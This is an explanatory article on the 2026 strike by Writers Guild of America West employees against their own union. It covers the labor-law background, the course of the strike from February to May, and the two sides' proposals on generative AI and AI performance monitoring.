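# The 2026 Writers Guild of America West staff strike and its AI protections

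## The staff, their union and their first contract

At noon on 17 February 2026, the employees of the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW), the Los Angeles union of film and television writers, went on strike against the union. The strikers were about 115 claims investigators, lawyers, coordinators, accountants and technicians who keep the union running, not the writers it represents. They wanted their first union contract, and they stayed out until May.

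The strike began at 12:00 p.m. on Tuesday, 17 February, according to WGAW's question-and-answer page for its members. Some summaries wrongly date it to March, which may be a confusion with 16 March, when the Guild opened contract talks with the Hollywood studios and staff picketed the building. By then, staff were entering their fifth week on strike, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Picket Union's First Day of Contract Negotiations* (2026).

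AI was one demand among several. On the day of the walkout, TheWrap's *WGA West Staff Goes on Strike Against Union Management* listed pay raises, protections against AI, and rules on discipline and grievances. Reuters gave much the same list in RTÉ's *Hollywood labour row as Writers Guild staff go on strike* (2026). A Los Angeles Times story carried by ArcaMax put AI first, which may be why it came to look like the cause of the strike. When a reporter asked the strikers on the second day, they named no single issue and complained about how the Guild bargained, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Take to the Picket Lines*. On 26 March their negotiators sent the Guild a draft contract that accepted its AI clause (Tippy, Holmes and Brown, *PNWSU/WGSU Bargaining Proposals*, 2026), but the strike went on for six more weeks.

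The employees' request that the Guild protect them from AI drew notice because the Guild's own writers had struck the studios for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. The writers won a contract that, according to Fortune (2026), gave them more control of the technology.

### A union that is also an employer

The Guild says it dates to 1933. Its main work, according to WGAW's *Guide to the Guild*, is to negotiate and enforce the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the contract that covers most film and television writing. It negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies. A volunteer Board of Directors made up of writers sets the Guild's priorities.

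The Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), in New York, is a separate union with its own elected Council, executive director and staff. Writers generally join the guild on their side of the Mississippi. The two guilds negotiate the MBA together. In April 2026 their members ratified a new one, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, according to WGAW's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). The East guild had no part in the staff strike, but its employees already had a union contract, which the strikers in Los Angeles cited as a model.

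The Guild is a small employer, with about 160 employees in April 2026, according to a summary of the talks from WGAW (2026). Writers' dues pay their salaries and benefits. Salaries for the 115 or so employees in the dispute came to roughly $9 million a year, or about $78,000 each. These employees belong to the same health and pension funds as the writers. They cannot be writers under Guild contracts, since the Guild does not hire members of either guild.

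The Guild's constitution puts the executive director, Ellen Stutzman, in charge of the staff. The Board had no role in negotiating the staff contract, though Stutzman kept it informed. The writers, who paid for the staff and depended on their work, also had no role in the talks.

Guild management rejected comparisons between the Guild and the Hollywood studios. It told members that the AMPTP's companies make billions from writers' work, while the Guild is a non-profit funded by dues. The strikers still made the comparison, and Dylan Holmes, a Guild lawyer who co-chaired their bargaining committee, told TheWrap that the Guild had learned more from the AMPTP than from the rest of the labor movement.

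### Who was in the unit

In a draft contract dated 2 February 2026, WGAW (2026) listed 66 job titles in the staff's bargaining unit, the group of jobs that a union contract covers. On average, fewer than two people held each title.

Eight of the job titles contain the word "residuals", which refers to the payments writers receive when a film or program is reused. The Guild collects millions of dollars in residuals a year. Its residuals claims representatives investigate missing payments and pursue the companies that owe them, under agreements that go back to 1953. Other employees handle writing credits, which the Guild has the power to determine and which affect a writer's standing and income. Contracts and signatories staff deal with the companies, which must sign the Guild's agreement before they can hire a covered writer.

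The lawyers in the unit enforce all this through arbitration, in court and before the federal labor board, so some of the strikers, including Holmes, were practicing labor lawyers. A current WGAW job advertisement offers $125,000 to $150,000 for such a post. According to WGAW's *Membership*, the membership staff decide who is eligible to join and keep the lists of working writers that companies must supply. The unit also included software engineers, database administrators, the help desk, payroll accountants, policy analysts, organizers, and the assistant managers of the Guild's theater.

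Some of these people had worked on the 2023 writers' strike. Communications and organizing staff ran the training meetings for strike captains and later briefed the actors' union on the logistics of picketing.

Between 45 and 50 employees were outside the unit. WGAW put the number at around 50, but its later count of 115 unit members out of 160 employees leaves 45. Those outside were executives, managers, supervisors and "confidential" employees, a labor-law term for people who assist the managers responsible for labor relations. They kept working during the strike, and they included the managers who work most closely with the writers' negotiating committee. The Guild and the staff union had agreed on this boundary at the outset, in April 2025. In October 2025, the staff union accepted a rule for jobs created later. The two sides must meet within ten business days to decide whether a new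 job belongs in the unit, and if they can't agree, the labor board decides.

### From recognition to the first session

Employees of unions often have their own unions. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Voluntarily Recognizes Staff Union* mentions the staffs of the East guild, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the stage union Actors' Equity. The Guild's employees organized as the Writers Guild Staff Union (WGSU), a chapter of the Pacific Northwest Staff Union (PNWSU), which represents people who work for unions and non-profits. The PNWSU has no paid staff. Its president, Brandon Tippy, was working for a union local in Washington state while he led the negotiations alongside a committee of 27 Guild employees.

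On 22 April 2025 the staff asked the Guild to recognize their union. The Guild agreed the same day to a card check, in which a neutral person counts signed union cards in place of a government-run election. The organizers had cards from 81% of the staff. On 29 April, after the count confirmed a majority, the Guild formally recognized the union. (One line of the Guild's own page gives the year as 2026, a misprint.)

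More than four months then passed before bargaining began. By the Guild's account, the PNWSU first asked for dates on 23 July, the Guild offered 21 dates six days later, and the union chose 9 September. Most of the delay therefore doesn't look like stalling by the Guild. The staff union complains about what happened once the talks began.

### The rules of bargaining

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that enforces the law on private-sector unions. Once an employer has recognized a union, the two must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over mandatory subjects, such as wages, hours, vacation and safety. An employer generally may not change any of these without bargaining first. Some business decisions are not mandatory subjects, but the employer must still bargain over their effects on employees, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and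 Obligations*. A decision to bring in AI could plausibly be in either group, which is one reason for a union to want a contract clause on AI.

Bargaining in good faith does not require either side to agree or make a concession. An employer may bargain hard, but it may not engage in surface bargaining, which means negotiating with no intention of reaching a deal. The two can be difficult to tell apart, and the Board looks at a party's whole conduct for signs of intent.

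The staff union accused the Guild of doing this. Kayley Nagle, of its negotiating committee, told TheWrap that the staff would spend five hours on a full response and get the Guild's reply, with few changes, in ten minutes. The Guild pointed to its 21 bargaining sessions and its repeated improvements to its offer. The number of sessions proves little, since a party can attend many sessions without trying to reach an agreement. The improved offers are stronger evidence for the Guild. The quick replies Nagle described would also be consistent with an employer that was bargaining hard and had already made up its mind on most points.

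If good-faith talks fail, the employer may declare an impasse, the point at which more bargaining would be useless, and put its last offer into effect. The union can dispute the impasse, and the Board then decides whether it was real. News reports use the word more loosely. TheWrap wrote of an impasse when the strike began, but the Guild did not declare one until 28 April.

An unfair labor practice is conduct by an employer or a union that the law forbids, such as surface bargaining or punishing employees for union activity. The staff union alleged both, along with surveillance of its supporters, and the Guild called the charges meritless. The type of strike affects the strikers' job security. An employer can't fire workers for striking for better pay, but it can permanently replace them. According to the NLRB, it can do neither to workers who strike over its unfair labor practices. Any union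 with a plausible charge therefore has good reason to call its strike an unfair-labor-practice strike, whatever else it wants from the employer. The charge may still be true, but the name of the strike is weak evidence of why the workers walked out.

Negotiators reach a tentative agreement when they accept the wording of an article or of a whole contract. The agreement takes effect only after the union's members vote to ratify the contract. A "just cause" clause requires the employer to have a fair and provable reason to discipline or dismiss someone. Without such a clause, most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid.

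A union enforces its contract through grievance and arbitration. The drafts from both sides set out nearly the same procedure. The union has fifteen business days after learning of a problem to send a written grievance to the executive director. The director meets the union within ten business days and answers in writing within ten more. If the union isn't satisfied with the answer, it has another ten to demand arbitration. The parties take turns crossing names off a list of nine neutral arbitrators until one is left, and that person's decision binds them both.

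### Why it took so long, and why nothing stopped a strike

The staff had no existing contract to amend, so the two sides had to settle the wording of every provision. The Guild's February draft had 33 articles, plus appendices and side letters, on subjects from jury duty to remote work. When the Guild bargains with the studios, by contrast, it proposes changes to a 700-page agreement whose foundations are 90 years old.

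The draft from Tippy and colleagues labels each clause with its status, which shows the pace of bargaining. The two sides tentatively agreed on the preamble on 4 October 2025, the joint labor-management committee on 29 October, and the rule that discipline requires just cause on 12 December. In late March 2026, the steps of discipline, the pay scale and part of the no-strike clause were still open.

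Nagle had expected a deal in less than two months, which was very optimistic. The average wait for a first contract is 463 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). That average probably understates the wait, because it leaves out unions that never got a contract. The Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labor think tank, cites a study in which 43% of new unions still had no contract after two years, and in which unfair labor practices by employers were associated with longer delays. The Guild's staff walked out 294 days after recognition and had a tentative deal after 374, so the length of the talks alone is poor evidence of bad faith.

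The lack of a contract also left the staff free to strike at any time. Most union contracts, including the writers' MBA, contain a no-strike clause, a promise not to walk out while the contract lasts. Where a contract exists, federal law also requires a party that wants to end or change it to give 60 days' notice, and bars that party from striking or locking out until the notice period ends or the contract expires, whichever is later. Negotiators on both sides therefore know months ahead when a strike could start.

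The Guild's staff had made no such promise and had no contract. The Guild acknowledged to its members that the staff union could therefore strike at any time. The staff also had no contractual protection against a lockout and no contractual right to take a dismissal to an arbitrator. The union went on strike in February, 27 days before the Guild was due to begin negotiations with the studios.

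## How the strike ran, from February to May 2026

The staff union told the Guild on 29 January 2026 that its members had authorized a strike. One hundred people voted and 82% of them said yes, according to TheWrap's *WGA West Staff Authorizes Strike Against Union Management*. The yes votes represented about 71% of the unit. The vote allowed the bargaining committee to call a strike when it chose, and the committee waited nineteen days before doing so. The threat grew more serious each week because the studio negotiations were due to begin on 16 March.

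The ballot was for a "ULP strike", a strike over unfair labor practices. The Guild replied that the allegations had no merit and that it had offered "comprehensive proposals". Its Board of Directors said it still supported the staff's right to take collective action.

### The charges and the Guild's answers

When it called the walkout, the staff union accused management of surveillance, retaliatory dismissals and surface bargaining, as TheWrap reported that day.

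The staff union's most concrete accusation is about dismissals. The first employee dismissed, a member of the organizing committee, lost their job in April 2025, one day before the union went public. The staff union filed a charge about it with the National Labor Relations Board in August. Two more dismissals followed in November, during the contract talks, and the staff union says these were retaliation too, according to TheWrap.

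On its page for members, WGAW says that it dismissed the first employee for poor performance, before the recognition drive began, and the other two for cause. It adds that the staff union represented those two during the disciplinary process and received the relevant information. The Guild also offered an interim procedure that would have let an arbitrator decide whether it had just cause in those two cases, but the staff union rejected the offer.

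A retaliation case usually depends on whether the employer knew about the union activity and whether it would have dismissed the person anyway. The date of the first dismissal helps the Guild less than it seems to. The organizers had cards from 81% of the staff by 22 April, so they must have been collecting them for some time, and a manager could have heard about it, though the timing doesn't show that any manager did. On the two later dismissals, the offer of arbitration is evidence for the Guild, since an employer with no good reason for a dismissal takes a risk by letting a neutral person judge it.

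There is much less information about the surveillance accusation, and an outsider can't judge it from the two sides' statements. The staff union's statement on the day of the walkout gave no dates, names or methods. The accusation was about watching for union activity, not the AI monitoring of work that the staff also wanted to restrict. The Guild replied in general terms that it had trained supervisors not to discuss the union with people in the unit, and that when the staff union alleges unfair treatment, it asks for evidence, investigates and takes corrective action if needed.

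The Guild answered the charge of surface bargaining by citing its record of meetings and offers, which included seven comprehensive proposals by 11 March. Its conduct during the strike is better evidence on this charge. The Guild twice told the staff union that it had finished bargaining, and both times it later offered more.

### Why the legal label mattered

The employer's right to replace workers who strike over pay comes from the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*. Replaced strikers keep a claim on suitable openings but may wait a long time for one. If workers who struck over unfair labor practices offer unconditionally to return, the employer must give them their jobs back, even if it has to dismiss their replacements.

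A strike counts as an unfair-labor-practice strike if the employer's unlawful conduct was one of its causes, even if there were others. A strike that begins over pay can also become one later, if the employer breaks the law in a way that prolongs it. The staff union could therefore want raises, seniority rights and limits on AI and still have the stronger protection given to unfair-labor-practice strikers, provided that at least one serious charge was true and the conduct it described had helped to cause or prolong the strike.

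Nobody knows for certain during a strike which kind it is, because the Board decides afterward, often long afterward. An employer that hires permanent replacements while charges are pending therefore risks owing jobs and back pay to everyone it refused to take back. That risk gives strikers some protection even before the charges are proved. Strikers also take a risk, because if their charges fail, the employer was entitled to replace them all along.

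The Guild doesn't appear to have hired permanent replacements for the more than one hundred strikers. Replacing striking union members would have been embarrassing for a Hollywood union, and that prospect may have restrained the Guild as much as the law did.

### The walkout

The strike began at noon on 17 February, after 19 bargaining sessions. At 1:55 p.m. the Guild emailed everyone in the unit to ask whether they intended to work for the rest of the week. It had already cut off their access to the building and the computer systems, for what it called security reasons, and said it needed to know whose access to restore and whom to pay. It added that employees did not have to answer and that it would not retaliate against anyone for striking or working. The Guild later published the email's text, apparently to answer suggestions that it had locked the staff out or was recruiting people to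 break the strike.

About two dozen staff members picketed the headquarters, at Fairfax Avenue and 3rd Street, the next day. They brought an inflatable rat, which American unions use to shame employers, and jeered at a man carrying a box into the building. According to a sign on the door, the building was closed indefinitely except to people who were working or had authorization.

The closure first affected writers, who lost the use of the library and the member lounge. The Guild suspended committee meetings, panels, classes and screenings at its theater. It also canceled two meetings that week where writers and the negotiating committee were to discuss the writers' priorities for the studio talks. Managers monitored the Guild's inboxes for urgent problems, such as a writer's current contract dispute.

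The Guild said the strike would have minimal effect on the studio negotiations because the managers involved were still at work. Members of its communications team shook their heads at this on the picket line. One of them, communications director Bob Hopkinson, told TheWrap that in 2023 the staff had built the system that carried information from the negotiators to Guild members.

The staff could put little financial pressure on the Guild, which has few sales for a strike to stop. Its income is mostly writers' dues, which presumably kept arriving while its payroll fell. With unit salaries at roughly $9 million a year, the Guild saved about $170,000 for each week the whole unit stayed out. The staff could still make life harder for the writers, who elect the Guild's leaders, and embarrass the Guild, itself a labor union, by picketing it.

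The strikers felt the loss of pay at once. Their average salary of $78,000 came to $1,500 a week. Supporters gave nearly $22,000 to a hardship fund in the first three days, or about $190 per striker.

### The writers take sides

The staff union said in the first week that it didn't plan to aim its campaign at the writers, who had their own contract to think about. But on 24 February dozens of writers joined the picket line for a solidarity rally, bringing the crowd to about 120, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Throw Support Behind Striking Guild Staffers* (2026).

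Several were captains, the volunteers who organize other writers during a strike, and had worked alongside the staff in 2023. Jackie Penn said the staff had reached the picket lines before any writers that year and were the last to leave each day. Joe Russo pointed out that the staff process writers' residuals and claims for late pay. CK Kiechel, another former strike captain, thought the Guild needed to settle with its employees before 16 March to present a united front to the studios.

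It's hard to know how many writers agreed with the strikers, because the Guild has thousands of members and the rally drew only 120 people, some of them staff. But the rally does show that the strikers had support among the most active members, whom the Guild would need if its own talks failed and the writers had to strike.

The Guild's elected leaders supported management but avoided attacking the strike itself. Its president, the writer Michele Mulroney, repeatedly said that the staff had a right to strike. The writers on the negotiating committee kept working with Ellen Stutzman, the executive director whose management the staff were striking against, to prepare for the talks with the studios.

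### The offer of 22 February and the awards show

The two sides met again on Sunday, 22 February, five days into the strike. The Guild improved its offer on pay and discipline. The staff union repeated its charge of surface bargaining, and the Guild concluded that the union was unwilling to engage.

The strikers expected another bargaining session on the evening of the solidarity rally. According to the staff union, managers instead asked for a phone call. They said they would not bargain any further, and that the Guild would cancel its annual awards show if the staff did not accept the existing offer by Friday. The staff union made this public on Instagram, calling the threat an attempt to turn writers against the staff (TheWrap, *Writers Guild West Threatens to Cancel Awards Show*, 2026).

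Friday passed without a deal. On Sunday, 1 March, the Guild's Board canceled the Los Angeles ceremony, which was to take place a week later at the JW Marriott hotel. In WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Cancels Los Angeles Awards Show* (2026), Mulroney said that a labor union would not ask its guests to cross a picket line. The honorees were to have included the director James Cameron. The Guild promised refunds to sponsors and ticket holders and a later celebration for the nominees. The East guild, whose staff belong to the United Steelworkers and were not on strike, held its New York ceremony on 8 March as planned. The Los Angeles nominees had until the end of 2 March to buy tickets to it.

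The two explanations for the cancellation could both be true. The staff would almost certainly have picketed the hotel, and many writers and actors would have refused to cross the picket line, so the Guild could hardly have held a normal show. But if the staff union's account of the phone call is right, the Guild also used the show as a bargaining tool by tying it to a deadline for accepting an offer. The Guild's announcement doesn't mention a deadline.

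The threat put rather little pressure on the staff. They lost an event that many of them said they were proud to produce, but the Guild lost its main public event of the year, and its nominees lost their ceremony. Each side could blame the other for the loss. Comedian Atsuko Okatsuka, a Guild member who was to have hosted the show, sided with the staff and announced that she would headline a benefit for them.

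### The offer of 11 March and the pickets at the studio talks

According to the staff union, the Guild said in February that it would not bargain any further. On 11 March it returned with its seventh comprehensive proposal, which it valued at $800,000 in extra pay in the first year. The Guild was saving that much on salaries in less than five weeks of the strike.

TheWrap's *WGA West Boosts Offer to Striking Staff Union, but Deal Is Rejected* (2026) gives the two sides' differing accounts of what came next. The staff union said that the parties began to make real progress that evening, although Stutzman was not in the room. It said that managers phoned the next morning with an ultimatum that the staff drop core demands such as seniority and job protections. Stutzman told writers in a memo on 13 March that the staff union had rejected the improved offer. She wrote that a union always has the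 right to decide how long to strike, and that the Guild would now give its full attention to the studios.

An employer may lawfully hold firm on seniority for as long as it likes, so an ultimatum is not unlawful in itself. The Guild had also just raised its pay offer, which makes it less likely that it planned never to agree. The staff's stronger complaint is about how the Guild bargained. They say that bargaining sessions twice led to a phone call in which managers said they would go no further. The Guild appears to have been ready to wait. On its page for members, which it updated around this time, it wrote that the staff union would eventually accept a contract or "end the strike without a contract agreement".

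Waiting put pressure on the Guild too, because the writers' contract with the studios was due to expire on 1 May and their health fund was in financial trouble. On 16 March the Guild and the studios met at the headquarters of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, on Wilshire Boulevard, and the strikers moved their picket line there.

The Guild's negotiators, several of them working writers, now had to cross a picket line to bargain for their own union's contract. Two weeks earlier, the Guild had canceled its awards because it would not ask guests to cross one. The Guild argued that it had a duty to its members to negotiate even while its staff were on strike. That was reasonable, since the contract was about to expire and an awards show could be postponed, but it made the Guild easy for the strikers to criticize. According to a later Guild memo, picketers called writers "scabs", an insult for strikebreakers.

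The pickets embarrassed the Guild but did not stop its talks with the studios. They may have made the Guild less willing to meet the staff's demands. One of its objections to the staff union's proposals was that a staff contract expiring at the same time as the writers' contract would let the staff strike during studio negotiations again.

### The "strike-ending" proposal

In the last week of March, while the studio talks continued, the staff union published a full draft contract and an open letter to Stutzman. It proposed that the Guild accept the draft, use it as the basis for negotiating the remaining issues, or agree within 60 days to go before a third party from California's State Mediation and Conciliation Service. The union asked for an answer by 11:59 p.m. on Monday, 30 March, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Delivers 'Strike-Ending' Contract Proposal to WGA West*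 (2026).

The letter listed four issues still blocking an agreement: promotions and transfers, layoffs, the no-strike clause, and the pay scale. AI was not among them, since the Guild's AI clause had been accepted in the draft.

Publishing the draft pressured the Guild to explain to its own members why it would not sign. It also helped the staff union legally. When one side publishes a complete contract and offers to negotiate from it, or to bring in an outsider, the other side has a harder time claiming later that more bargaining would be useless.

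The staff union's letter asked for a no-strike clause that "does not insist on a permissive subject of bargaining", a phrase plainly written with the labor board in mind. The two sides may discuss a permissive subject if both wish, but neither may hold out for it until the talks break down. By calling part of the Guild's clause permissive, the staff union was suggesting that the Guild was breaking the law by insisting on it. No-strike clauses in general are a mandatory subject, so whether the staff union was correct would depend on the clause's exact wording.

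The Guild did not accept the draft, and the deadline passed.

### Health coverage and the writers' deal

The strikers then lost their health insurance. The staff union announced the loss on social media around 31 March (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). They were no longer eligible, according to Mahoning Matters' *Writers Guild staff union reaches deal, ending strike after nearly three months* (2026). The Guild pays a percentage of its employees' salaries into the health fund that they share with the writers. Their eligibility presumably ran out because they had no salary and so brought in no contributions. The Guild treated the loss as an administrative matter.

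Losing health insurance was probably the hardest part of the strike for many of the staff. Most people can put off some spending for six weeks, but someone in the middle of medical treatment can't go without insurance. Whether or not the loss was a deliberate tactic, it made each further week of the strike from April onward harder on the staff than the weeks before.

On 3 April the PNWSU filed another charge with the labor board. The NLRB's docket, *Writers Guild of America West (WGAW)* (2026), lists three allegations: bad-faith bargaining, changing terms without bargaining, and changing employees' terms and conditions in a discriminatory way. The timing suggests that the last two concerned the insurance, but the docket doesn't give the facts behind them.

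The next day, Saturday, 4 April, the writers reached a tentative four-year deal with the studios, less than three weeks after talks began. Its main gain was more money for the health fund. The Guild's negotiators had rescued the plan within days of the Guild's own striking employees dropping out of it. The Guild later complained that the strikers had tried to disrupt negotiations that benefited them as members of the plan.

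The deal took away most of the staff's leverage. Until then, a long staff strike might have weakened the Guild in its talks with the studios, or left it short of experienced people if the writers went on strike in May. Now there would be no writers' strike, and the Guild's executives had time for the staff dispute. The writers ratified the contract on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456, or just over 90% in favor, according to WGAW. The staff strike had not turned many of them against it.

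On 8 April the Guild sent the staff union a new proposal. By the end of the month, the proposal included the higher health contributions that the studios had just agreed to pay under the deal.

### The Guild declares an impasse

On Tuesday, 28 April, the 71st day of the strike, the Guild told writers that it had been at an impasse with the staff union "for some time" and that its 8 April proposal was its final offer. Guild managers were to meet the staff union that night to explain again why they considered the remaining demands unworkable, according to Deadline's *WGA West Notifies Writers Of Final Offer To Staff Union*.

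Much of the memo was about the strikers' behavior. The Guild said that during the studio talks they had blocked writers from entering the SAG-AFTRA building and spread misinformation. It also said that picketers had hit Guild staff with picket signs, according to *WGA West Accuses Its Staffers of Violence and Intimidation* (Maddaus, 2026). The Guild accused a PNWSU officer of shoving one of its outside lawyers to keep him out of the building. It said groups of strikers had gone to Stutzman's home on several days in a row, up to five times a day, and called this "absolutely unacceptable".

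The memo said that labor law did not protect most of this conduct and that some of it was illegal. An employer may refuse to take back a striker who commits serious misconduct on a picket line, whatever kind of strike it is. Hitting or shoving people could count as serious misconduct, but calling someone a scab generally doesn't. Whether picketing a manager's house counts depends on local law and on what the picketers do there.

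The Guild made these accusations in a memo that was also meant to persuade writers that its final offer was fair. Deadline noted that the memo mentioned no disciplinary action against anyone. The staff union sent its own memo the next day, which, as TheWrap reported it, discussed the offer but did not address the accusations. TheWrap separately reported that protests took place outside Stutzman's home, but the claims of violence rest on the Guild's word.

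The staff union's memo said the Guild had rejected a counterproposal to adopt the layoff and no-strike terms that the East guild has with its own employees and to change the rules on long-service pay. The staff had also asked for mediation by the state service, which had recently helped settle a dispute between the Los Angeles school district and its teachers. A mediator can suggest terms but not impose them, so the Guild would have risked little by agreeing. It refused, saying mediation would give "false hope" of a middle ground that did not exist and might prolong the strike. TheWrap's *WGA West Rejects Counterproposal From Staff Union* sets out both positions.

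The staff union also argued that the Guild's offer was not legally a final offer. It said a genuine impasse requires meaningful bargaining in good faith and a clear understanding on both sides that more talks would be futile. This is close to the test the Board has used since *Taft Broadcasting* (1967), which considers the bargaining history, both sides' good faith, the length of the talks, the importance of the disputed issues, and what the parties understood at the time.

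The Guild had a respectable case on some of these points, because the parties had been bargaining for more than seven months and were stuck on issues that mattered a great deal to both. Its case was weakest on the last point, because one side can't create an impasse by announcing it, and the staff union was still making counterproposals and asking for a mediator.

The unfair labor practice charges mattered here for a second time. An employer can't rely on an impasse that its own unlawful conduct helped cause. The violation must be serious, still uncorrected, and connected to the failure of the talks. Proof of surface bargaining would clearly qualify, because an employer that never intended to agree can't claim that honest bargaining was exhausted. A retaliatory dismissal might qualify if it damaged the negotiations or became one of the issues in dispute. The three dismissals had become an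 issue in dispute, since the staff union wanted the Guild to submit them to arbitration.

The Guild doesn't appear to have imposed its final offer. Even with a valid impasse, it would have gained little by doing so while the staff were on strike. An employer also can't impose a no-strike clause, because a union gives up the right to strike only by agreeing to. The Guild therefore needed the staff union's agreement to get the promise it wanted, that the staff would not disrupt its future campaigns and events.

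The declaration probably worked better as a message to the strikers that they would gain nothing by holding out longer. By then, they had gone ten weeks without pay and about four without insurance.

### The deal and the vote

After several more days of talks, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on Friday, 8 May. It included some changes to the Guild's final offer, among them a role for seniority in layoffs, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* (2026). The Guild said in a one-sentence statement that it was pleased to have reached an agreement.

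This outcome weakens the Guild's claim of an impasse, because the parties reached a compromise ten days after the Guild said there was no middle ground. The declaration itself may well have broken the deadlock by convincing the staff union to give up demands it would otherwise have kept, and the staff did settle for less than they had asked for in March. But the Guild also made concessions, so further bargaining had not been useless.

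The outcome also weakens the charge of surface bargaining. The Guild improved its offer in February, March and May and then reached a contract, which makes it hard to believe that it bargained through the whole strike without meaning to reach one. The strike might have changed its intentions, though, so the deal doesn't prove that the Guild bargained honestly in the autumn of 2025.

The bargaining committee recommended a yes vote, and the strike was to continue until members ratified the contract. They did so the next day, 9 May, with 89% in favor, a larger majority than had voted to authorize the strike. The strike lasted 82 days, counting both the first and the last. TheWrap's headline on 8 May called it a 79-day strike, a slight undercount. If everyone in the unit stayed out throughout, each striker lost about $17,000 at the average salary, and the Guild saved roughly $2 million in salaries.

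On 21 May the labor board's general counsel, whose office investigates and prosecutes charges, issued a letter dismissing the case the PNWSU had filed on 3 April. The board releases such letters only on request, so the reasons are not on the public docket. A dismissal usually means that investigators found too little evidence to prosecute, which would favor the Guild. The docket still listed the case as open in June, perhaps because a union can appeal a dismissal.

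The letter applies only to that charge. The Board numbered two other cases against the Guild separately, as 31-CA-370832 and 31-CA-381687. TheWrap's report on the settlement mentioned the staff union's charges over the dismissals but no ruling on them. By then, the kind of strike it had been mattered much less, because the strikers were returning to their jobs under a contract.

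## What the two sides proposed on AI

The staff union and the Guild argued about AI that might replace staff and AI that managers might use to monitor them and judge their performance. By mid-January, a month before the strike, the Guild had offered to rule out job losses from generative AI, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about monitoring.

News reports tended not to distinguish between AI that monitors staff and AI that replaces them. In March, TheWrap quoted the staff union's demand for "robust protections from artificial intelligence in the workplace", which could mean either. The Los Angeles Times story on ArcaMax mentioned concerns about the growth and use of AI. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Awards Canceled in LA Over Staffers' Strike*, from 1 March, describes the demand more clearly than other press reports, as protection against software that would surveil employees and monitor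 their performance. It doesn't mention replacement. Readers who remembered the 2023 writers' strike could easily have assumed that the staff, like the writers, feared being replaced.

The staff had practical reasons to worry about monitoring. Much of their work produces records that software can count, such as calls, emails, claims and documents. A residuals claims representative who spent a morning tracing one difficult payment might look idle in a count of calls answered. Under both sides' draft contracts, poor performance could lead in stages from a warning to dismissal, so a misleading count could eventually contribute to a dismissal.

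### The positions in January

The Guild published a four-page comparison of the two sides' proposals on 29 January, the day the staff union announced its strike vote. It shows the proposals as they stood on 17 January, after 18 bargaining sessions. The Guild wrote that it had no intention of using generative AI (systems that produce text or other content from patterns in data). If it ever did, it said, it would bargain with the staff union first, the affected employees would get paid training, and no one would lose a job as a result.

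The Guild also wrote the staff union's column. It said the staff union "appears to agree in concept" with these terms, but had proposed contract language that "could have unintended consequences". For example, the Guild said the language could stop it from using anything that could conceivably be called AI to evaluate employees' productivity, accuracy or attendance. The language could also rule out tools that guard against misuse of money or confidential information, according to the Guild.

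"Agree in concept" fairly described the two sides' positions on job losses, but it wrongly implied that the rest of their disagreement was only about wording. The staff union may not have meant to ban fraud detection, but a ban on AI that rates employees' productivity was hardly unintended, since the union was asking for limits on performance monitoring.

The staff probably won a concession on job losses in bargaining during the autumn, before anyone voted to strike. WGAW's page for members lists "robust AI protections that preserve bargaining unit positions" among the improvements the Guild made after its first proposal.

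The A.V. Club's *WGA West staff strikes as talks with guild leadership fall apart* quotes the staff union's own comparison chart, in which the union complained that management could use AI to surveil, hire or discipline people without bargaining over that decision. This is the closest thing to a public account of the demand in the union's own words. Most of the detail about its proposal comes from the Guild, which was arguing against it.

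On 2 February the Guild turned its position into a seven-paragraph contract article. Under the draft, neither generative AI nor "agentic" AI, which acts without a human, would reduce the number of positions in the bargaining unit. The staff union would get 60 days' notice of some uses and could take violations to arbitration. The only paragraph that came close to covering monitoring required any data that AI systems collected or processed to comply with privacy law, and barred the Guild from using it to undermine collective bargaining rights. Nothing in the article stopped a manager from using AI to assess an employee's work.

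The two sides had not yet agreed on the AI article. The savings clause directly after it, which covers what happens if a court strikes down part of the contract, had a label showing that both sides had accepted its wording in October, but the AI article had no such label.

### The dispute over monitoring in March

The Guild updated its comparison on 11 March, more than three weeks into the strike. Its own column on AI was the same as in January, but its description of the staff union's proposal had changed in one respect. According to WGAW, the staff union still wanted to keep AI out of judgments about productivity, accuracy and attendance, but would now bar AI tools that protected money and confidential information only if they amounted to "individualized employee surveillance".

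The Guild put that phrase in quotation marks, so it probably came from the staff union's proposal. The staff union may have added it after January, narrowing its demand to meet one of the Guild's objections, or the Guild may have left it out of the earlier summary. The first explanation seems more likely, because the staff union made other concessions between the two comparisons. It cut its request for paid holidays from 20 to 18 a year and lowered the minimum first-year raise it wanted from 11% to 8%.

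With the phrase included, the ban would have left the Guild a good deal of freedom. It would presumably have allowed software that checked every outgoing payment for duplicates, but not software that recorded every file a particular employee opened. A general tool that finds something suspicious is a harder case. If a scan of all payments found several odd ones approved by the same person, the Guild would want to look at that person's other work, and the staff union might have called this individualized surveillance.

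On its page for members, WGAW objected that the proposal could prevent it from tracking calls and emails received and answered, documents reviewed, and attendance, or from assessing employees' workflow generally. It said it already used technology for some of these functions, to protect members' information and to manage a remote workforce. It did not say which functions, or whether any of the technology was AI.

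Part of this objection was reasonable. The staff could work from home two days a week, and managers need a way to check whether writers' calls are being answered. The Guild also handles writers' money and confidential contracts, so it would be careless not to check for misuse. A badly worded ban could have forced the Guild to switch off ordinary office software, or at least to argue before an arbitrator about whether a call log counts as AI.

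But the objection relied on the broadest possible meaning of "AI", a problem the Guild had already avoided in its own article by excluding "traditional AI" and any technology it was already using. The Guild could have offered a monitoring ban with the same exceptions, which would have restricted only new tools, but none of its published proposals does so. The staff might have rejected such an offer if they objected to the existing tools. It's also hard for an outsider to judge how broad the staff union's ban was, because the published descriptions of it are the Guild's paraphrases.

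### The staff union accepts the Guild's article

The staff union did not cite AI when it told TheWrap why it had rejected the Guild's 11 March offer. On 26 March, the union sent the Guild its "strike-ending" draft contract.

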